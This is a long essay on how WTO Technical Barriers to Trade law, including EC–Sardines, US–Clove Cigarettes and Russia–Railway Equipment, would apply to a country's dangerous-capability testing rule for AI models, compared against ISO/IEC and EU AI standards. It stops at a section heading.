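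In *EC–Sardines*, Peru relied on a Codex standard for canned sardines, and the WTO Appellate Body rejected the EU's argument that only standards adopted by consensus could count as relevant international standards. ISO/IEC Guide 2 includes consensus in its definition of a standard, but Annex 1.2 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade leaves it out, and under an explanatory note the Agreement also covers documents that are not based on consensus. The Appellate Body concluded that the negotiators had dropped the requirement deliberately.

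*EC–Sardines* held that an international standard need not be adopted by consensus, but that may no longer be the law. The Six Principles, which include consensus, have carried more weight since *US–Tuna II*, decided ten years later. In that case, the Appellate Body expressly declined to decide whether an international standard must be based on consensus, because the appeal concerned only the body that had approved the standard. A future panel could follow *EC–Sardines*, the only direct ruling, or use the Six Principles to move away from it. It would be unwise to ignore a standard just because some countries had voted against it.

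### Guidelines that only suggest a rule

International bodies publish many documents that advise governments. Australia tried to use one as an international standard when it defended its 2011 law on plain tobacco packaging, which requires all packs to look alike apart from the brand name. The document was a set of guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which recommend that governments consider such a measure. If the guidelines counted as an international standard, Australia could claim the presumption in Article 2.5.

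According to Third World Network, the panel found that the guidelines gave the treaty's parties important guidance but that Australia had not shown them to be a "standard" for plain packaging. The guidelines had international support, since the treaty has about 180 parties, but a regulator who reads that it should consider plain packaging still has to work out most of the specification.

Australia still won the dispute. According to the WTO's summary, the Appellate Body upheld the findings that the measures could contribute meaningfully to public health and that the complainants had not shown them to be more trade-restrictive than necessary. A government can therefore defend a rule that isn't based on an international standard, but it doesn't get the presumption.

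Much of what governments have agreed on AI is at least as vague as the tobacco guidelines. For example, a summit declaration that developers should evaluate their models for severe risks contains no test that a laboratory could carry out. Both A and a complainant would have trouble relying on it in a dispute.

### "Relevant" and "imminent"

A standard must also be relevant, but this requirement is easy to meet. In *EC–Sardines*, the Appellate Body accepted the dictionary meaning, "bearing upon or relating to the matter in hand". The EU argued that its regulation dealt with one species of fish, while the Codex standard covered that species and 20 others. The Appellate Body found the standard relevant because both texts covered that species and the regulation also affected sellers of the others. A standard can therefore be relevant even if it covers much more than the regulation does.

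The duty covers the "relevant parts" of a standard. A regulator can set aside parts unrelated to its rule, but it can't leave out relevant parts because it dislikes them. If an AI testing standard had chapters on vocabulary, test planning, reporting and privacy, the regulator might be able to ignore the privacy chapter. It couldn't use the vocabulary and drop the reporting rules merely because they were inconvenient.

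An unpublished standard counts if its completion is "imminent", which the panel in the same case read as "likely to happen without delay". No WTO tribunal has said how many months that means. A regulator can check the official stage of each ISO or IEC project. A full standard normally passes through a committee draft, a 12-week vote on an enquiry draft and often an eight-week vote on the final text. Completion is probably imminent once a project reaches its last vote, but it is not imminent when a committee has only just approved the project for drafting.

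A can't avoid the duty by legislating first. The Appellate Body held that Article 2.4 covers regulations already in force, rejecting the EU's argument that it applied only when a government was preparing or adopting one. The panel had pointed out that governments could otherwise escape a coming standard by passing their own rules early. A will have to check its rule again whenever a relevant standard appears, which in AI could be often.

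### How much power this gives private bodies

Together, these rulings give standards bodies a good deal of influence over law. ISO and IEC are private associations based in Geneva. Their members are national standards bodies, some of which are also private, and companies supply many of the experts who draft the standards. Their standards are voluntary when published, but Article 2.4 requires all WTO Members to use them as a basis for regulation, whether or not their own experts helped draft them or any parliament has voted on them.

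The approval of Office Open XML, the format behind Microsoft's Word and Excel files, shows why this worries people. ISO and IEC approved it in 2008 under a fast-track procedure, after it had failed its first vote the year before. The national bodies of Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed and lost. ISO's voting rules allow a draft to pass with up to a quarter of the votes against it, and *EC–Sardines* suggests that such opposition doesn't prevent a standard from counting as an international standard under the TBT Agreement.

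Defenders of the system reply that the Six Principles constrain the standards bodies. Weiss (2016) argues that a standard is international because of the process behind it, not the name of the body that wrote it. Weiss was writing on the website of ASTM International, a US-based standards body that benefits from this view because it wants governments to treat its documents like those of ISO. But the argument also means that the large bodies cannot rely on their reputations. *Tuna* likewise reads the 2012 ruling as defining standards broadly and then checking their quality more carefully before giving them legal effect.

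The reply works well against formal exclusion but less well against everything else. The AIDCP lost its status because it controlled its own membership. It's much harder to show that a body is closed in practice when every country may attend but only rich countries and large companies can afford to send experts to dozens of meetings. The principles also don't bind the standards bodies directly. The main penalty for ignoring them is that a tribunal may later refuse to treat a document as international, which can happen only if somebody brings a case.

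Once a standards body has issued a standard for AI evaluations, a government that wants a different test has to be ready to explain why. Calling this "legislative power" is too strong, because governments may depart from a standard that doesn't suit their legitimate objectives, and Article 2.4 doesn't require them to regulate in the first place.

### What ISO and IEC have written about AI

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint subcommittee called SC 42. The documents closest to A's rule are these:

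| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management systems for organizations that develop, provide or use AI | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on managing risks from AI | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Assessing how an AI system affects people and society | Published 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems | Published 2025 |
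| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave | In draft in 2025 |

None of the published documents specifies a dangerous-capability evaluation. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organization runs itself, requiring it to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. It contains no biology questions, no practice network to attack and no limit on how much help a model may give a novice. An auditor could certify two developers that look for different dangers in their models, as long as each had a sound process for choosing them.

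ISO/IEC 42001 may not be a "standard" for a product rule, because Annex 1.2 covers products and related processes and production methods, while ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization manages AI. A complainant could argue that better management leads to safer models, but this connection is loose, and a panel might want something closer to the "sufficient nexus" that the Appellate Body mentioned in *Seal Products*.

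The testing documents fit better. TS 42119-2 adapts general software testing practice to AI, including how to plan tests and which kinds to use. "TS" stands for technical specification, which ISO and IEC can publish when a subject is still developing or there isn't yet enough agreement for a full standard. Under *EC–Sardines*, this lower level of agreement probably doesn't disqualify TS 42119-2 as a relevant international standard.

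A red-teaming standard would come closer still. It could specify who should be on the testing team, how they plan and record their attempts, and what they put in the report. But a general method for finding faults has to work for a bank's chatbot as well as a frontier model, so it is unlikely to specify the three things A most needs to know: which tasks to set, how much effort testers must put into getting the model to perform them, and what result is too dangerous.

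ISO/IEC 17025, a much older standard for laboratories, is also relevant to A. It covers matters such as staff competence, the validity of methods and the reporting of results. A would have trouble explaining under Article 5.4 why its AI laboratory should ignore all of it. Dangerous capability may have no unit of measurement, but a laboratory can still record what it did and have a second team repeat it.

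### Applying the test to four candidates

**An ISO/IEC standard** easily meets the conditions for the issuing body. National standards bodies from around the world can join ISO and IEC, and both clearly have recognized activities in standardization. The published testing document is limited by its content, however. A complainant could argue today that A must use it for vocabulary and test planning, but couldn't use it to show that A chose the wrong biological-weapons test. If SC 42 wrote a standard for dangerous-capability evaluations, that standard would almost certainly qualify.

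**A European standard** doesn't count as international. CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards bodies, admit national members only from Europe and some neighbouring countries, and Annex 1.5 of the Agreement classes a body open to only some Members as regional. The harmonised standards they are writing for the EU AI Act are also meant for high-risk systems, not for evaluating general-purpose models. A may copy them but doesn't have to, and doing so wouldn't give it the presumption in Article 2.5. CEN and CENELEC have agreements with ISO and IEC that allow the same text to become both a European and an international standard. If that happened, the international version would count.

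**A protocol from the network of state AI institutes** would probably have the best technical content, because several of these institutes carry out such evaluations themselves. Nine countries and the EU launched the network in November 2024, and it took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its members have run joint tests. Neither its loose structure nor its short record disqualifies it, because a "body" needs no constitution and one standard can be enough.

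The obstacle is the openness requirement. The network's ten founding members are a small share of the WTO's 166, and China was not among them. A body can be open even if few have joined, but the network would have to admit any WTO Member's relevant institute more or less automatically on request. If the existing members choose whom to admit, the network is in the same position as the AIDCP. The body must be open at every stage of a standard's development, so a protocol finished before the network opened up still wouldn't qualify. The institutes would have to redo the work in an open process or take their draft to ISO and IEC through their national standards bodies.

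A document from the institutes could also fail to qualify as a standard because of its content. A research report on what they learned from testing a model together is not a set of rules or guidelines for common and repeated use. The institutes would have to publish a method that another laboratory could follow, and present it as intended for general use.

**A laboratory's published safety framework**, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, most clearly fails to qualify as a relevant international standard. These documents describe which capabilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. Some are more specific about dangerous capabilities than anything from ISO and IEC. But Members' institutions can't join a company as they could a standards body, and the company can rewrite its framework at any time and has an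 obvious interest in a test that its own models pass. These problems would remain even if other developers adopted the same framework. A could still borrow ideas from it, and the company could offer them to a standards committee, as Microsoft did with its format.

ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that also writes technical standards, have tried to coordinate such work. In December 2025 they convened an AI standards summit in Seoul and issued a joint statement. The summit could not have given any AI standard special status under the TBT Agreement. The WTO's influence comes mainly through the TBT Committee, which continues to promote the Six Principles. The WTO reported that speakers stressed them again at the November 2026 meeting, in a session on data standards that let different systems work together.

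A's officials can therefore record that they found no international standard for the central part of their test. They did find one for running the laboratory and a more general one for planning the tests, and A's rule has to take account of both. A should also keep watching the red-teaming project, because a finished standard would apply to the rule even if A had adopted the rule years earlier.

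## Basing the rule on the standard or justifying a departure

A can take account of a standard without copying it, and Article 2.4 excuses A from using one that would be ineffective or inappropriate. The WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* gives fundamental climatic or geographical factors and fundamental technological problems as examples of good reasons. A country with 120-volt sockets could cite a fundamental technological problem to reject a kettle standard written for 230 volts.

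Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows a standard is presumed to create no unnecessary obstacle to trade. The presumption is rebuttable, so a complainant can still win by proving that the rule restricts trade more than it needs to. The presumption also doesn't protect the regulator against a claim of discrimination.

Qualifying for the presumption in Article 2.5 is harder than complying with Article 2.4. In a 1998 dispute over hormone-treated beef, the Appellate Body held that a measure can be "based on" a standard without conforming to it. Article 2.5 instead uses "in accordance with", which suggests a closer match, so a regulator that builds on a standard and adds its own requirements might satisfy Article 2.4 but not qualify for the presumption. The presumption also covers only the objectives that Article 2.2 names, which are national security, preventing deception, health and safety,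 and the environment. A biological-weapons test fits this list, but a rule against biased hiring software may not, even if it follows an ISO standard word for word.

### The sardine case

The leading case on Article 2.4 is *EC–Sardines*. *Sardina pilchardus* lives mainly in the eastern North Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Peru cans *Sardinops sagax*, a Pacific fish of the same family but a different genus. The Codex standard, first adopted in 1978, covers both. It reserves the plain name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus* but lets sellers call the other 20 species "X sardines", where X is a country, a geographic area, the species or its common name. The EU's 1989 regulation reserved the word "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus* alone, so a Peruvian firm could not sell its fish there as "Peruvian sardines".

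The EU argued that the standard let each country choose between "X sardines" and a fish's common name alone. In its report on the appeal, *European Communities* (2002), the WTO Appellate Body checked the equally authentic French version. The French lacks a comma that appears in the English, which makes it clear that the common name is only one of the things X can stand for.

The EU also said it had used the standard as a basis, because its regulation contained the clause reserving "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*. It argued that a "rational relationship" between the two texts was enough. The Appellate Body found nothing in Article 2.4 to support this. From dictionary definitions such as "main constituent" and "determining principle", it concluded that the relationship must be very strong and very close. It declined to define the relationship further, but held that, at a minimum, a standard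 can't be the basis for a regulation that contradicts it. The EU regulation contradicted the Codex standard by prohibiting a name that the standard allowed.

Here too, the Appellate Body rejected the EU's argument that its rule concerned only one species. It compared the argument to saying that a minimum driving age of 16 has nothing to do with people under 16.

If a future testing standard let developers test their own models and A accepted only its own laboratory, A would contradict the standard in much the same way, even if it had copied everything else. The answer is less clear when a regulation adds requirements on points the standard doesn't address. These additions don't contradict the standard, but if they are extensive, the standard may no longer be the regulation's main constituent.

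#### What "ineffective" and "inappropriate" mean

The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that effectiveness concerns a standard's results and appropriateness concerns its nature. A standard can therefore fail on one and not the other. An AI safety test could be ineffective because its questions are public. A test in which novices used a model to make a real pathogen might give very informative results, but it would be an inappropriate way to protect public health.

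The EU said it was pursuing market transparency, consumer protection and fair competition, and Peru accepted all three aims as legitimate. All three depended on the factual claim that European consumers took "sardines" to mean only *Sardina pilchardus*. The panel said that if this were true, the Codex standard would be ineffective or inappropriate. It looked at dictionaries and fish databases, some of which the European Commission had supported, as well as naming rules in several EU countries and a letter from the UK Consumers' Association. The EU submitted tins, labels and supermarket receipts to show that shoppers expected each fish to have its own name, but these didn't persuade the panel. The EU then offered letters from other European consumer groups at the interim review stage, and the panel refused to consider them.

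#### Who has to prove it

The panel had placed the burden of proof on the EU, partly because a regulator knows its own objectives best. The WTO Appellate Body reversed this, reasoning that the second half of Article 2.4 limits the duty's scope and is not an exception the regulator must prove. The complainant must show both that the regulator didn't use the standard as a basis and that the standard would have been effective and appropriate.

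That could be difficult for a government that knows little about why another government adopted its rule. The Appellate Body replied that Article 2.5 obliges regulators to explain their rules on request, that enquiry points must answer reasonable questions, and that more information comes out during a dispute. Peru objected that a regulator might not answer fully, but the Appellate Body said it had to assume good faith.

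The EU still lost after the reversal, because the panel had also found Peru's evidence sufficient, and the Appellate Body upheld that finding. Yet the panel's key factual finding was that nobody had established the EU's claim about consumers, which sounds as if the EU still had to prove it. A regulator whose departure depends on a fact should be ready to prove that fact, whoever formally bears the burden of proof.

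### The different excuse for testing procedures

Article 2.4 covers A's limit on what models may be able to do. Article 5.4 covers the test of whether a model stays within that limit, and it allows different reasons for departing from international guidance.

| | Article 2.4: regulations | Article 5.4: assessment procedures |
|---|---|---|
| What the government must use | Relevant international standards | Relevant guides or recommendations from international standardizing bodies |
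| When it may depart | They would be an ineffective or inappropriate means of achieving its objectives | They are inappropriate for the Member concerned |
| Reasons given as examples | Climate, geography, technological problems | The same, plus national security, deceptive practices, health, safety, the environment and infrastructural problems |
| Explanation | On request, under Article 2.5, if the rule may significantly affect trade | On request, as part of the exception itself |
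| Presumption for following the guidance | Yes, for the objectives named in Article 2.2 | None |

The 1979 Standards Code let governments depart from standards that were "inappropriate for the Parties concerned", for reasons that included security and safety. This exception covered both regulations and assessment procedures. The negotiators of the 1995 Agreement rewrote it for regulations but kept most of the old wording for assessment procedures, in Article 5.4.

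This makes it easier for A to defend its test than its limit. Under Article 2.4, safety is the objective, and the argument is about whether the standard would achieve it. Under Article 5.4, safety or national security can be the reason that foreign guidance doesn't suit A. But naming one of these reasons isn't enough. A concern about weapons might explain why A refuses to publish its test questions, but not why the laboratory ignores ISO/IEC 17025's rules on keeping records.

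Article 5.4 doesn't settle who bears the burden of proof. The reasoning in *EC–Sardines* would place it on the complainant, since here too the exception limits when the duty applies. But the exception includes the words "as duly explained upon request", so a government that has refused to give its reasons is in a poor position to rely on it.

### How often governments follow standards

Nobody seems to know how often national rules follow international standards. In *The Use of International Standards in Technical Regulation*, a study for the OECD, Fliess, Gonzales and colleagues found that governments kept incomplete records in incompatible formats. The researchers responded by designing a common template for recording which standards a regulation uses. In *OECD Provides a New Tool for Governments* (2016), Fliess and Schonfeld noted that regulators get plenty of guidance on using international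 standards, and asked how well they do it in practice.

WTO notifications can't fill this gap. The International Trade Administration (2026), part of the US Commerce Department, explains that governments must notify the WTO of a measure if it may significantly affect trade and either departs from international standards or covers a subject that has none. A count of notifications therefore leaves out many of the rules that follow a standard, and combines rules that depart from a standard with rules that had none to follow. The agency also found that technical barriers potentially affected 94.1% of US exports by value between 2016 and 2025, according to ANSI's *ITA Releases Infographic Tracking Technical Barriers to Trade* (2026). That figure indicates how much trade new rules might affect, but not how often governments departed from a standard.

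There is better evidence on voluntary standards. About 85% of the projects at DIN, Germany's national standards body, come from European or international work. The number of international standards has also grown, from 132 ISO standards in 1960 to 11,461 in 2000 and 20,953 in the latest count (World Bank, 2025).

### What harmonization does to trade

*No double standards* (Schmidt and Steingress, 2022) estimates how much trade grows when countries adopt the same voluntary standard. Schmidt and Steingress matched standards to products and followed trade between pairs of countries from 1995 to 2014, covering 20 industrialized countries and several major emerging economies. They treated a standard as harmonized when a national body adopted one that another country had also released. They compared how trade changed for products with and without newly harmonized standards (difference-in-differences).

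Harmonization raised trade in the affected product by 0.59% on average. The effect is small, but more than 40% of the combinations of product and country pair had a harmonized standard released in any given year. Schmidt and Steingress estimate that harmonization added 0.30 percentage points a year to world trade growth, five times the contribution of tariff cuts in the same period.

Firms may push for common standards for products they already expect to sell abroad, which would make harmonization's effect on trade look larger than it is. The economists therefore checked that trade in the two groups of products had followed similar trends beforehand. They also used adoptions by neighbouring countries to predict when a country would adopt a standard, and got similar estimates. These checks make a causal effect plausible, though they can't rule out every other explanation.

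In French customs records, exports rose by 1.1% for the largest quarter of exporters, with no significant effect on other exporters or on the number of firms exporting. Schmidt and Steingress's explanation is that only firms with large sales can recover the cost of redesigning a product to meet a standard.

Duplicated tests could still hurt small exporters most, despite this finding, because the study covers voluntary standards. A small firm can ignore those if following them isn't profitable, but it can't ignore A's test. If ten countries accepted one $2 million evaluation instead of demanding one each, every developer selling in all ten would save $18 million, and this would matter most to the smallest. Earlier research that the economists review gives this view some support. Reyes (2011) found that more US firms began exporting electronics to the EU after it harmonized its standards. Chen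 and Mattoo (2008), however, found that when a group of countries harmonized their rules, trade within the group rose but exports from excluded countries could fall.

The data doesn't include model developers, and the sample ends in 2014. The study gives reason to expect gains from a common AI test, but we can't estimate their size from the 0.59% figure.

### Why Europe is writing its own AI standards

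CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, could in principle adopt the ISO/IEC documents on AI instead of writing new ones. They have adopted some, including the vocabulary. But a provider is presumed to comply with the AI Act only if it follows a standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, and such a standard has to match the Act closely.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the process. The European Commission sends a request listing the legal provisions that need standards. JTC 21, a joint committee of the two bodies, drafts the text and adds an annex linking the standard's requirements to specific provisions of the law. Independent consultants appointed by the Commission check these links before the national standards bodies vote. ISO and IEC write standards for the whole world, so they have no reason to provide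 such an annex.

The ISO standard and the AI Act also address different risks. ISO's general approach, which ISO/IEC 23894 applies to AI, treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, while the AI Act is about harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A bank may manage the risks to its own objectives well even if its credit model unfairly rejects some applicants.

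Bisconti and Galisai recommend using global clauses wherever possible and writing new text only where EU law creates duties with no direct counterpart elsewhere. This is close to what WTO law requires. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so Article 2.4 doesn't apply to them directly, but the code of good practice in Annex 3 of the TBT Agreement places a similar duty on standards bodies. The exception to that duty mentions "an insufficient level of protection", which would help CEN and CENELEC if an ISO/IEC text protected people less than the AI Act requires.

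#### Standards that fit European values

Article 40(3) of the AI Act asks standards writers to take account of existing international standards that are "consistent with Union values, fundamental rights and interests". The South Korean trade official 고 reads the quoted phrase as a condition on the harmonised standards themselves. Either way, the EU can set aside an international standard because it conflicts with European values.

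"Interests" is the weakest of these grounds under WTO law because it could include the interests of European companies, and the Agreement is meant to prevent members from rejecting a standard to protect those. Protecting fundamental rights, however, is very likely a legitimate objective, since the list in Article 2.2 is open.

Under Article 41, the Commission may also adopt its own technical requirements, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or produce standards that don't follow the request or adequately address fundamental rights. A provider that follows a common specification gets the same presumption as one that follows a harmonised standard. A provider that doesn't follow it must show that its alternative is at least equivalent.

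고 sees a possible breach of Article 5.4 if the EU decided that an ISO/IEC standard fell short on rights and then imposed its own specifications. Article 5.4 would apply if the specification told auditors how to examine a system. But a specification that said how representative the training data must be would elaborate the regulation itself, and a complainant would do better to use Article 2.4. The EU would also argue that providers can choose another solution. The strength of that defence depends on how willing the Commission is to accept alternatives, and justifying one could cost a small foreign firm more than following the specification.

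#### China's objections

Governments have already argued about this fallback outside the AI Act. In 2025 the EU proposed adding common specifications to many of its other product laws, through one proposal for regulations and a companion proposal for directives. The China WTO/TBT National Notification & Enquiry Center responded to the companion proposal in *Comments from P. R. China on Notification G/TBT/N/EU/1145* (2025). On radio equipment, it complained that the text didn't make clear how common specifications related to harmonised standards, or how the EU would develop and withdraw them. China wanted the EU to use them only where harmonised standards didn't fully cover a requirement. It also asked for an open drafting process that included the firms and others affected.

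In March 2026, the European Union replied to China's comments on the other proposal. It said that experts would draft common specifications through a transparent process and that manufacturers could choose whether to use them. It called the specifications a "fall-back tool" for when harmonised standards weren't available.

This reassures companies that already work with European standards, but it doesn't settle whether the EU complies with WTO rules. The EU's fallback depends on whether a European standard is available, while the duty under the TBT Agreement depends on whether an international standard exists. If ISO had published a suitable standard that CEN had not yet adopted, the Commission could use its fallback power under EU law and still breach Article 2.4.

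### Are capability tests easier to standardize?

고 doubts that governments can agree on international standards for the main risks of AI. Electrical standards deal with quantities such as voltage and leakage current, but bias and privacy involve values that differ between cultures and political systems. Liu and Lin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Trade Governance*, go further and warn against pushing for strong harmonization. One of their examples is how a self-driving car should behave when it can't avoid hurting somebody. They share the worry about the power that Article 2.4 gives private standards bodies, and favour softer cooperation that lets countries find rules that suit them.

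Their argument is strong for hiring software, because countries disagree about what counts as unfair treatment, but weaker for dangerous-capability evaluations. Hardly any government wants a chatbot to help its citizens make nerve gas, and whether a model can do so doesn't depend on the country where it is tested. Countries with very different politics could use the same method to test for this.

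But technical questions aren't necessarily easy to standardize. Bisconti and Galisai explain that the same model can give different outputs to the same input, and that small changes in the test data can greatly lower its performance. They suggest laboratories should aim for stable measurements rather than identical outputs, and report confidence intervals and how much the results vary between runs.

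If a model completes a dangerous task in 10 of 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 17%. Two competent laboratories applying a 10% limit could therefore easily reach opposite verdicts on the same model. With 1,000 attempts and 100 successes, the range narrows to about 8% to 12%, but the testing costs much more. These ranges are also valid only if the testers elicited the model's best performance, and running more attempts cannot guarantee that.

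Where a government sets the limit does depend on its values. A country with good disease surveillance and plenty of vaccine capacity might tolerate a somewhat more capable model than a country without them. For capability tests, an international standard could specify how to run the test and report the result, and each government could set its own limit. This would also simplify the legal position, because A's limit couldn't contradict the standard if the standard didn't set one. Bisconti and Galisai propose a similar division for AI in general, with common standards for methods and sector-specific standards for thresholds.

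### If a weak standard appears

A may instead face a weak standard. For example, ISO and IEC might publish one under which developers test their own models on a public list of harmful requests, and a model passes if it refuses 95% of them. Developers could train their models to refuse the requests on the list, but a user might still get the same help by rewording a request or by modifying a copy of the model's weights so that it no longer refuses.

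A's rule contradicts this standard, because A would ban some models that pass it. A complainant could therefore easily show that A didn't use the standard as a basis, but would then have to show that the standard was an effective and appropriate way to achieve A's objective. This depends partly on how A describes the objective. If it is "preventing models from giving novices significant help in making biological weapons", tests other than A's might achieve it. A panel would probably not accept "ensuring that models pass A's evaluation", because only A's own test could achieve that.

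A needs evidence that the standard fails. The best evidence would be a comparison in which A's laboratory ran both tests on the same models and found that some models that passed the international test still gave novices substantial help. General statements about the dangers of AI would be much less useful, just as supermarket receipts in the sardines dispute didn't prove what Europeans understood the word "sardine" to mean.

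A also has to justify each departure separately. If the list of requests is ineffective, A may replace the list, but it can't discard a sensible chapter on reporting. A could defend its demand for the weights if its testers have no other way to check what a model does without its refusals. The weakness of the list wouldn't justify A's insistence on a laboratory in its own territory, since a foreign laboratory could use a better list too. A could also cite security and safety under Article 5.4 to defend departures in the procedure, and it should have its explanation ready before anyone asks.

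Because A departed from the standard, it would have to win without the presumption, as Australia did in the plain packaging dispute. A should run the comparison before it adopts the rule, because a panel may refuse late evidence, as one did with the EU's letters from consumer groups.

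## Choosing whom the test applies to and how strict it may be

Other governments can challenge A's rule even if it doesn't ignore any international standard. Article 2.1 of the TBT Agreement requires A's regulation to treat imports no less favourably than like products made in A or any other country, and Article 5.1.1 requires equal access to the test. Articles 2.2 and 5.1.2 limit how much the regulation and the test may restrict trade. A rule can be necessary and still discriminate, as the United States' ban on flavoured cigarettes did.

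### Clove and menthol

In 2009 Congress banned cigarettes with flavours such as clove and cherry, to discourage young people from smoking, but exempted menthol. Nearly all the clove cigarettes on the US market came from Indonesia, while American companies made nearly all the menthol ones. In *US–Clove Cigarettes*, the panel found that Indonesia had not shown the ban to be more trade-restrictive than necessary, but the United States still lost under Article 2.1.

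Article 2.1 contains no list of exceptions, so read literally, it might forbid any distinction that happens to hurt imports. According to *Taking Stock* (Du 2015), the Appellate Body first explored how far the article reaches in the cigarette case and two others, one on tuna and one on meat labels. It began by asking whether the products were "like", which depends on how closely they compete. Health risks matter to this question only if they affect competition, for example because buyers avoid the riskier product. In the cigarette case, the Appellate Body found that clove and menthol cigarettes were like products.

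The Appellate Body then compared imports as a group with like domestic products as a group. The ban removed most of the Indonesian products and left the American ones on sale, so it had a detrimental impact on the imports. A detrimental impact isn't a breach if it stems exclusively from a "legitimate regulatory distinction", which a tribunal judges by whether the rule is even-handed in its design and operation.

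The United States said that banning menthol might send millions of smokers into withdrawal, strain the health system and create a black market. The Appellate Body wasn't persuaded, because those smokers could still get nicotine from ordinary cigarettes. Menthol masks the harshness of tobacco, as clove does, and appeals to young people for the same reason, so exempting it conflicted with the law's purpose of reducing youth smoking.

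In the meat case, *US–COOL*, US law required shops to label meat with its country of origin, so the firms that raised and slaughtered the animals had to keep detailed records of where each one had been. Much of that information never reached the labels. The cheapest way to comply was to use only American animals, which hurt Canadian and Mexican farmers. The Appellate Body found that the record-keeping was out of proportion to what shoppers learned, and therefore not even-handed. An AI safety test would have a similar problem if the laboratory collected training records and weights from developers but based its verdict only on the answers to a list of questions.

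### A compute threshold that catches only foreigners

A sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations, without reference to nationality. But suppose four models compete in A's market, and A's officials give each one a quick screening test on dangerous biology.

| Model | Developer | Training operations | Screening score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Foreign | 3 × 10^26 | 74 |
| Q | Foreign | 1.4 × 10^26 | 69 |
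| R | Domestic | 9 × 10^25 | 72 |
| S | Domestic | 2 × 10^25 | 31 |

Only P and Q need the 90-day test, so the whole burden falls on foreign developers and there is a detrimental impact. A can explain why it exempts S, which has little knowledge of dangerous biology, but not why it exempts R, which scores higher than Q. R's exemption is comparable to the one for menthol cigarettes in *US – Clove Cigarettes*. If R had scored 35, the threshold would have separated the riskier models from the others, and A would have a good defence even though every model it tested was foreign.

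A could reply that the amount of computation is easy to check in a developer's records, that it is known before the model is finished, and that California uses the same figure. These are decent arguments, and California's use of the figure suggests that A didn't pick it to spare its own industry. A threshold of 9.5 × 10^25, just above the largest domestic model, would look much more suspicious. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so a threshold that tracks risk this year may not do so in two years. The safest fix is to add a second trigger that requires the full test for any model scoring above a set level on the screening test, which would include R.

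Most countries have no developer close to 10^26 operations. If A is one of them and its firms make nothing that competes with the foreign models, A has no like domestic product to favour. It would still have to treat foreign countries alike, so it couldn't set a threshold that covered American and Chinese models but exempted an equally capable French one.

### Equal access to the test

Article 5.1.1 protects suppliers' access to the assessment. The leading case is about railway equipment, which Russia requires to be certified. Russia's certification body inspects the manufacturers' factories every year. Between April 2014 and August 2015 it issued 14 instructions suspending the certificates of Ukrainian manufacturers, saying that it wasn't safe to send Russian inspectors to Ukraine. It also returned new applications without considering them.

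Railway equipment had been Ukraine's most valuable export to Russia, worth $3.2 billion in 2011, according to The Moscow Times (2018). Sales later fell to less than $150 million a year. The certificates can't explain the whole drop, because relations between the two countries had collapsed, but a maker without a certificate could not sell in Russia.

Access must be equal only "in a comparable situation", and the panel gave Russia a good deal of freedom under this phrase. According to Linklaters' *TBT jurisprudence*, the panel thought the phrase allowed the same policy flexibility as the legitimate regulatory distinction does under Article 2.1. The panel weighed the suppliers' interests against the inspectors' safety and concluded that Russia had stayed within its discretion.

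In its February 2020 report on *Russia–Railway Equipment*, the WTO Appellate Body rejected this approach. It held that Article 5.1.1 calls for no balancing and gives the importing government no margin of discretion. The question is whether the Russian body could in fact carry out its checks at these particular factories as it could elsewhere. Danger to inspectors can make situations different, and Russia didn't have to wait until somebody was hurt. But the panel had relied on evidence about Ukraine in general. One of its main sources, a UN human rights report, described the armed conflict as confined to the Donbass and Crimea, where none of the factories were. Officials from the EU, India and other places had been travelling to Ukraine throughout.

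The Appellate Body reversed the panel's findings under Article 5.1.1 on both the suspensions and the refused applications. It didn't find that Russia had broken the rule, because the panel had not established how safe the factories' own regions were.

A must therefore base any refusal to test on facts about the developer concerned. If a foreign company won't answer the laboratory's questions, A can argue that the company's situation isn't comparable to that of companies that do. But A can't turn away every developer from an unfriendly country on the ground that companies there are generally secretive. Article 5.1.1 also covers where testing happens, so if A's testers visit domestic developers' offices, foreign developers must have access to on-site testing under conditions no less favourable.

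### How strict is too strict

A manufacturer that has adapted its product to a foreign rule still has to prove that the product complies. McDaniels and Karttunen (2016) point out in *Trade, Testing and Toasters* that duplication, delay and discrimination at this stage can add significantly to trade costs. Article 2.2 covers the rule itself, and Article 5.1.2 covers the procedures for proving compliance.

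Under Article 2.2, a technical regulation may restrict trade only as far as its legitimate objective requires. A tribunal weighs how much the regulation contributes to that objective, and how bad the consequences of failing to achieve it would be, against how much the regulation restricts trade. It then usually compares the regulation with alternatives that the complainant proposes. An alternative counts against the regulator if it restricts trade less, contributes as much to the objective, and is reasonably available.

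Article 5.1.2 is similar, but the only purpose it gives a testing procedure is to provide **adequate confidence** that products meet the regulation. A procedure may not be stricter than that requires, again taking account of the risks if a product doesn't conform. "Strict" is also broader than "trade-restrictive". The railway panel thought a procedure could be stricter than necessary without restricting trade as such. A demand for a model's weights might therefore be stricter than necessary even if every developer complied and kept selling.

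A government may treat two products differently, even if it is equally unsure whether they conform, because the risks of non-conformity differ. 고 gives the example of medical devices and high-voltage parts, which can justify stricter checks than ordinary toys. The harm doesn't have to come from a defect in the usual sense. *Trade Rules for Industry 4.0* shows that governments have notified the WTO of rules on 3D printers and drones because they worried about people misusing them, for instance to make weapons. A has the same kind of worry about its models.

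#### The railway inspections

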